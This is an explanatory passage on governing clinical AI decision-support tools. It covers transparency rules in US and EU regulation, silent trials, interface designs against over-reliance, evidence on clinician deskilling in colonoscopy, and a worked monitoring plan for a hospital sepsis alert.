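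According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the attributes include the tool's output, its intended uses, its unsuitable uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers must also disclose whether the tool uses particular demographic data or social factors. They had until 31 December 2024 to provide the information in plain language, on the screen or through a link.

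The same office, now called ASTP/ONC, wants to drop the requirement. According to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, it published a proposed rule on 29 December 2025, and comments closed on 27 February 2026. The proposal would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven others. One of the revisions would abolish the model-card requirements. The office still presented this as a proposal in late August 2026, and vendors have to keep providing the information until it adopts a final rule.

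Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason is plausible for bedside decisions. A nurse who sees a red card on a tablet is unlikely to follow a link to a description of the training data, and the experiments on explanations give little reason to expect that reading it would improve the nurse's decisions.

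Model cards are most useful to the people who choose the software, so they shouldn't be judged by whether clinicians use them at the bedside. If a card showed that a sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, a hospital could ask how well the model performed before doctors suspected an infection. Without the rule requiring model cards, hospitals would have to negotiate for this information, and small hospitals have less bargaining power. Losing the rule would matter most for software that falls outside the FDA's definition of a device, because no regulator would have reviewed it.

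### The EU AI Act and the risk-management standard

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both the companies that supply high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale, as most software that informs diagnosis or treatment does. Article 13 requires suppliers to make these systems transparent enough for a hospital to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Suppliers must also provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of patients.

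Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness is a weak safeguard, however. Even AI training did not fully protect the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial from wrong advice.

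The Act, as adopted in 2024, said these duties would apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 August 2028. A hospital writing a contract should check which date is in force, and can ask for the Article 13 information before then.

Liability law may give suppliers another reason to document their models. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reads the directive broadly, warning that a product is presumed defective if its manufacturer does not disclose or cannot explain how an AI system reached an output. The directive itself ties the presumption more closely to a failure to disclose evidence, and a manufacturer of an opaque model can still disclose its tests,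 data and records of past errors.

In 2023, British and American standards bodies published BS/AAMI 34971, voluntary guidance on managing the risks of machine learning in medical devices. It explains how to apply ISO 14971, the general standard on medical device risk. Manufacturers using ISO 14971 list the ways a product could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, reduce the risks, and keep checking after the product goes on sale. BS/AAMI 34971 describes additional hazards that are typical of machine learning, including biased data and users who trust the output too much.

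This approach suits opaque models because a manufacturer can work out what would happen if a sepsis score were wrong, even if it can't explain the score. ISO 14971 also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. Manufacturers should first try to make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and only then turn to warnings and training. By this ranking, warning nurses about automation bias is a much weaker control than designing the software to give no score when an essential blood result is missing.

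### Whether a busy non-expert could do the review

In its examples of software that passes the independent-review test, the FDA expects the professional to have "sufficient time and training". Some of the tasks in the recommended review are far more realistic than others.

| What the professional has to judge | Could a busy non-expert do it? |
|---|---|
| **Is the software meant for this patient?** | Yes, if the screen names the patients it is unsuitable for |
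| **Are the inputs correct and complete?** | Often, by comparing them with the patient or the record |
| **Do the training data resemble local patients?** | Rarely, because this requires figures for the hospital's own patients |
| **Were the validation studies sound?** | Rarely, because this takes statistical training and time |
| **How did the inputs lead to the recommendation?** | Usually for a guideline rule, but not for an opaque model |

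If a family doctor sees 25 patients a day and the software makes one recommendation for each, a three-minute review of each recommendation would take 75 minutes a day, while a 20-second check of the inputs would take about eight minutes. For the depression program, the FDA wants doctors to have access to the full clinical studies, but reading even one properly could take longer than the appointment.

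The FDA accepts that people cannot review software's advice in an emergency, but it treats other decisions as if there were enough time. A doctor in a ten-minute appointment for chronic back pain may have only a few seconds for the software. Many exempt products will be used under this kind of time pressure.

Inadequate training is as much of an obstacle as lack of time. Duke's nurses were trained to use Sepsis Watch but still felt unable to assess its validity. Even when a check is quick, clinicians may check the wrong thing. In Chanda and colleagues' study, for example, physicians accepted wrong answers that a source seemed to support.

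A hospital can make the review more realistic by dividing it up. Specialists can assess the training data and validation studies before the hospital buys the software, and again when the software changes. The doctor or nurse then only has to check whether the tool suits this patient and whether the inputs are right. American law doesn't require hospitals to do this. The independent-review test concerns what the software enables a professional to do, regardless of how professionals actually use it. The FDA's draft for drug companies is more demanding because it recommends testing the person and the model together.

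Reviewing a recommendation also achieves little if the reviewer can't reject it. Melissa Beebe, the Sacramento nurse, spotted the kind of missing information that the FDA wants professionals to see, but she could not override the sepsis alert on her own. The FDA's guidance doesn't cover that situation. Under the EU's AI Act, a hospital would have to give the people who oversee a high-risk system the training and authority to do so.

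## Designing, training for and monitoring the use of a model

American law does not specify how professionals should use clinical software, so each hospital has to decide this. The hospital makes some of these decisions before staff see any output, and others throughout the model's use.

### Before staff see the output

Before clinicians use a model, the hospital can run it silently on current patients, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's model. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test of a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the original data. In the silent trial, it flagged all 523 kidneys as needing surgery, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

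The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The model performed worse mainly because the developers had trained it on JPEG images and the new images were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. After retraining, the model reached at least 0.91 in a second silent trial of 711 kidneys. A doctor looking at one prediction could hardly have guessed that the file format was the problem.

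Even a successful silent trial can leave a model's performance uncertain for some groups of patients. Kwong and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% for girls in the second trial, but only six of the 75 obstructed kidneys belonged to girls. Detecting all six is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 60%.

Silent trials also reveal mistakes in how developers chose their data. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a medical record, notes that developers sometimes exclude patients for reasons that nobody could know at the time of the prediction. They might, for example, exclude everyone who went home within a day, although the live model has to score those patients too. A silent trial can also show how much work the model will create. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, Duke's developers calculate the number of alerts per shift and the time needed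 to assess each one.

The main drawback of a silent trial is delay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at a children's hospital that took six months and covered 1,052 admissions. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that in the United States, an ethics board may also have to decide whether the software is a medical device. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy models, notes that there is no formal guidance on silent trials. An international project called CANAIRI is drafting some, and its leader wants the trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. That seems reasonable for models that affect treatment, since finding out that a model flags every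 patient is worth a six-month delay.

The hospital can then put the model's limits on one page. For the kidney model, the hospital might tell staff not to use it for children over five, who accounted for only six of the 711 kidneys in the second trial, and to treat results for girls as less certain. Staff shouldn't have to remember the file format, because the software can reject files in the wrong format. There is little direct evidence that such a page prevents errors, but it takes only a few hours to write and some effort to keep up to date.

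The hospital also has to decide who may override the model. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, warns that clinicians may find it less risky to agree with an AI than to defend overruling it. Whoever examines the patient should therefore be able to stop an unsafe action at once, give a brief reason and call a senior colleague. This authority would have helped Melissa Beebe, who needed a doctor's approval to override a sepsis alert. It will also let staff dismiss some correct alerts, so the hospital has to audit overrides.

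### Asking for a judgement first

Software can show its advice immediately or ask for the user's judgement first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato 2022) compared the two in a radiology task. Participants who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, which reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. In the earlier 1,000-case example, the user could gain from adopting right advice in 230 cases and from resisting wrong advice in only 80. Asking first would improve overall accuracy only if it raised the resistance rate by almost three times as much as it lowered the adoption rate.

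Fogliato also reports that participants who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. A hospital that asks clinicians to answer first could correct for this by automatically sending serious disagreements to a second clinician.

Asking users for their own answer before showing them the model's advice is one example of a cognitive forcing step, a design feature that makes people think before they accept advice. Other steps make users wait for the advice or request it. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested all three on lay people in a task about food. The steps reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Clinicians might get around a step they dislike, such as by typing any answer just to see the advice.

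*If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) asked ophthalmologists about forcing steps for reading photographs of the retina. The obvious difficulty is time. In the proposed design, doctors first assess the photograph without AI. Those who see disease must justify their view before learning what the AI found, while those who see none are shown any area the AI marked. If neither finds disease, the doctor gets a message that the AI agrees. This saves time on healthy patients, but if the doctor and the AI miss the same disease, the message falsely reassures the doctor.

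With a chatbot, the order also matters because the model reads what the doctor types. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) concerns a system that asks clinicians if they want to share their own assessment before it analyses the case. As the title indicates, what they share can make the advice better or harmful. Doctors who want an independent opinion should write down their diagnosis but not share it until the model has given its own.

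Asking users for their own judgment before showing the model's advice makes most sense when they are about as accurate as the model and a wrong action is hard to reverse. If the model is much more accurate and a delay of minutes matters, showing the advice immediately is probably better.

### Uncertainty, abstention and detail on demand

Clinicians often want to know how uncertain a model is, but the way this is displayed can confuse them. A nurse might take "90% confident" to mean that the patient has a 90% chance of sepsis, or that the model is right about 90% of all patients. The first reading is the intended one, but it holds only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 patients given that figure have sepsis. Hospitals can check calibration against their own records.

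The best evidence for uncertainty displays here is the trial of 72 doctors in which warning lights and benchmark results together improved diagnostic scores. The trial didn't test whether people understood a probability. A hospital can check whether its staff understand a display by asking 15 future users to explain it in their own words. If a fifth of all users would misread it, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 15 will.

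A model can also abstain when it is unsure and refer the case to a person. Suppose a model is right about 850 of 1,000 cases and abstains on the 200 where it is least confident. If it would have been right about only 120 of those, its accuracy on the cases it answers rises from 85% to 91% (730 of 800). Abstaining withholds 80 wrong answers that users might have followed, but also 120 right ones that might have helped them. Staff must also assess the 200 cases, which may be the hardest, without the model's help.

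A model that abstains only when its confidence is low will still make confident mistakes, but simple rules about the inputs can catch some of them. For instance, the kidney software could refuse PNG files. Staff have to know that a missing score doesn't mean low risk.

The AI Airlock participants favoured a short summary with further detail on demand. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, in *Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support*, redesigned an explanation screen this way after asking health professionals about a first version. In an experiment with the first version, explanations increased trust, but the experiment measured trust in correct suggestions, so it can't show whether users would reject wrong ones. It also didn't test the redesigned screen, which came later.

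| Design | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judgement first** | Reduced it in Fogliato's study | Increased it in Fogliato's study | An extra answer for every case |
| **Waiting for or requesting advice** | Reduced it among lay people | Probably increases it if users skip the advice | A pause or a click |
| **Uncertainty display** | Should reduce it if confidence is lower when the model is wrong | Could increase it if users see doubt everywhere | A few seconds to read |
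| **Abstention** | Prevents it in the cases referred | Withholds some right advice | Full unaided work on each referred case |
| **Detail on demand** | Unclear | Unclear | Little, unless users open the detail |

### What training can achieve

*How should we train clinicians for artificial intelligence in healthcare?* (Misra, Keane and Hogg, 2024) proposes a few hours of basic teaching for all clinicians, training in specific products for those who use them, and much deeper training for the few who lead the introduction of these products. Those leaders typically start at least two years before a tool goes live. Product training would cover which patients the product is unsuitable for and how its errors appear in practice, because clinicians can learn to recognise signs of a mistake without knowing what caused it.

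This advice is sensible, but it is opinion, and trials of such training are hard to find. General teaching about AI has had discouraging results. It did not fully protect the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial, and in the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who knew more about machine learning tended to make worse choices with more confidence. This is some evidence that a little knowledge of machine learning makes clinicians overconfident, although they weren't randomly assigned to learn about it. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a British position statement, also warns that AI tools may give people with little expertise unwarranted confidence, but it offers no measurements.

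Teaching people about a particular model's mistakes seems more promising. A hospital could take 20 old cases, including four or five that the model got wrong, and have staff discuss how they might have noticed the errors. Showing only mistakes might teach staff to distrust all of the model's advice. The hospital should test staff on new cases before and after the session, counting how often they accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. A one-hour session for 200 people takes 200 hours of staff time, and the hospital may have to repeat it when the vendor changes the model, because the new version may make different mistakes.

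### Whether clinicians lose skill

Training may also have to preserve skills that staff no longer practise. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

The most cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000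 colonoscopies.

After doctors began using AI, the share of their unaided colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. In the same period, the rate with AI was 25.3%, which was higher than without it but no higher than before the doctors had ever used it. If using AI makes doctors perform worse on days without it, trials that compare days with and without AI exaggerate its benefit.

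But the study was observational, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggested that heavier workloads might have made doctors hurried or tired. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

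Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they may have changed their habits instead. Doctors who expect a box to appear around each growth may search less carefully on days without boxes. This would be easier to reverse than a true loss of skill, but just as harmful to patients on those days.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so only the changes between these periods are comparable with the Polish figures.

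| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after starting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poland, 19 experienced** | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on AI-free days |
| **Norway, 6 experienced** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| **Norway, 7 inexperienced** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

The unaided rate didn't change significantly in either Norwegian group. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, since their doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still alternating between working with and without it. But the trial can't exclude a moderate loss, because its confidence intervals are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points in either group. Three of the inexperienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout,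 which could have hidden a decline.

A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre over three years. These doctors, like the Polish ones, used AI for some patients and not for others, but their unaided detection did not decline, so alternating doesn't always make doctors worse. This study wasn't randomised either, and doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers' answer to critics, attributes the gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. Such differences would also make other comparisons between the groups less certain.

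*Augmentation or erosion?* identified only the Polish study as direct evidence of clinical skill loss, and the study's own paper describes it as hypothesis-generating. Given this and the later results, a hospital should treat loss of skill as a risk to measure, not as an established effect.

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. A hospital can use simulations or old cases for some of this practice, so that patients don't lose the benefit of a useful tool. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds that the unaided cases should be comparable in difficulty. Clinicians get more help with hard cases, so the help may otherwise seem to have made them worse.

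Hospitals can't easily audit individual doctors this way. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% power takes about 820 colonoscopies before and 820 after. The Polish doctors averaged 76 unaided colonoscopies each over the whole study.

### Auditing advice and noticing a decline

The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Accelerating effective and safe adoption of artificial intelligence in the healthcare system* (2023) summarises a workshop that called for a clear procedure for models that stop performing as intended, including possible withdrawal. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire models, so there is no well-tested threshold for adapting or retiring one.

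An audit starts with a log of each output, the model version, and what the user did and when. For a small random sample of patients, with and without alerts, the software should also prompt users for their judgement before showing the output.

Later outcomes can mislead people who review the alerts. If a nurse responds to a correct alert and early treatment stops the patient from deteriorating, the alert may look like a false alarm in the record.

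Accuracy can also decline too gradually for any single month to look alarming. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses:

new total = max(0, old total + missed cases this month − allowance)

The allowance lies between the number of misses the hospital expects and the number it would consider unacceptable. In ordinary months the total stays near zero, but several bad months in a row push it over a limit.

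### A monitoring plan for a sepsis alert

Every number in this plan is illustrative. Suppose a hospital wants to use a sepsis model on 2,000 admissions a month, of which 60 involve sepsis. The model catches 45 of those and raises 135 false alarms, so staff will get about six alerts a day.

Before launch, the hospital runs the model for three months without showing its output to staff. With 180 sepsis cases, the hospital can estimate the model's sensitivity of 75% to within about 6 percentage points. It sets 65% as the lowest acceptable sensitivity. If only 18 of the cases are patients with leukaemia, the margin for them is 20 points, so the hospital states in the one-page guide that the model's performance in leukaemia is unknown. Thirty nurses and doctors then each judge ten old cases, including three that the model got wrong, before and after seeing its output. This test should reveal serious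 over-reliance or under-reliance, but it is too small to compare two similar screen designs.

Every week, a data analyst checks for missing inputs and counts the alerts. The hospital expects 42 a week and investigates if there are fewer than 22 or more than 62. This check can detect a broken data feed long before anyone has confirmed which patients had sepsis.

Every month, staff look for missed cases among patients who had no alert but later had a positive blood culture, a move to intensive care or a diagnosis of sepsis. Fewer than 1 in 100 patients without an alert have sepsis, so reviewing them at random would be inefficient, but a small random sample helps check that the search isn't overlooking cases. The hospital expects 15 missed cases a month and would consider 24 unacceptable. It sets the allowance at 19 and the limit at 10.

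| Month | Missed cases | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 16 | 0 |
| **2** | 21 | 2 |
| **3** | 23 | 6 |
| **4** | 25 | 12 |

The total passes the limit in the fourth month. A rule triggered only by more than 25 misses in one month would not have detected the decline. If the number of sepsis cases varies a lot, the hospital should adjust the allowance each month.

Every quarter, two clinicians review 80 accepted alerts and 80 overridden ones without knowing what the staff decided. At 15 minutes per record, this takes 40 hours in total if one clinician reads each record, or 80 if both read every record.

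| Staff decision | Alerts in the quarter | Alerts reviewed | Sepsis in the sample | Estimated sepsis cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 180 | 80 | 48 | 108 |
| **Overridden** | 360 | 80 | 6 | 27 |

The reviewers found sepsis in 54 of the 160 sampled patients, or 34%, but only an estimated 135 of all 540 alerts, or 25%, were correct. The sample overstates the model's accuracy because staff accepted half of the sampled alerts but only a third of all alerts. The hospital therefore has to scale up the results for accepted and overridden alerts separately. More than 92% of overrides were right, but staff dismissed alerts for about 27 patients with sepsis. Because the sample included only six such cases, the true number could be from about 13 to 55.

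Every quarter, twenty staff members also judge ten old cases each without the model, to check their unaided skill. The sets of cases are similar in difficulty from one quarter to the next.

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| **An essential data feed fails, or the vendor changes the model without a local test** | Suspend the model at once |
| **Weekly alerts fall outside 22 to 62** | Investigate within two days |
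| **The CUSUM total exceeds 10** | Investigate, and suspend the model if nobody can explain and fix the decline within two weeks |
| **The model catches 104 or fewer of 180 sepsis cases in a quarter** | Suspend the model, because even the top of the confidence interval is below 65% |
| **Reviewers find sepsis in more than 10% of overridden alerts** | Review all recent overrides, then change the display or the training |
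| **Unaided accuracy falls by 10 percentage points** | Repeat the test with new cases and add practice without the model |

The hospital names one person on each shift who can suspend the model without waiting for a committee. That person has to tell every ward about the suspension, because nurses used to the alerts may otherwise assume that a lack of alerts means nobody has sepsis. The hospital then goes back to its previous way of screening patients, and runs the repaired model without showing staff its alerts until it meets the launch standard again.
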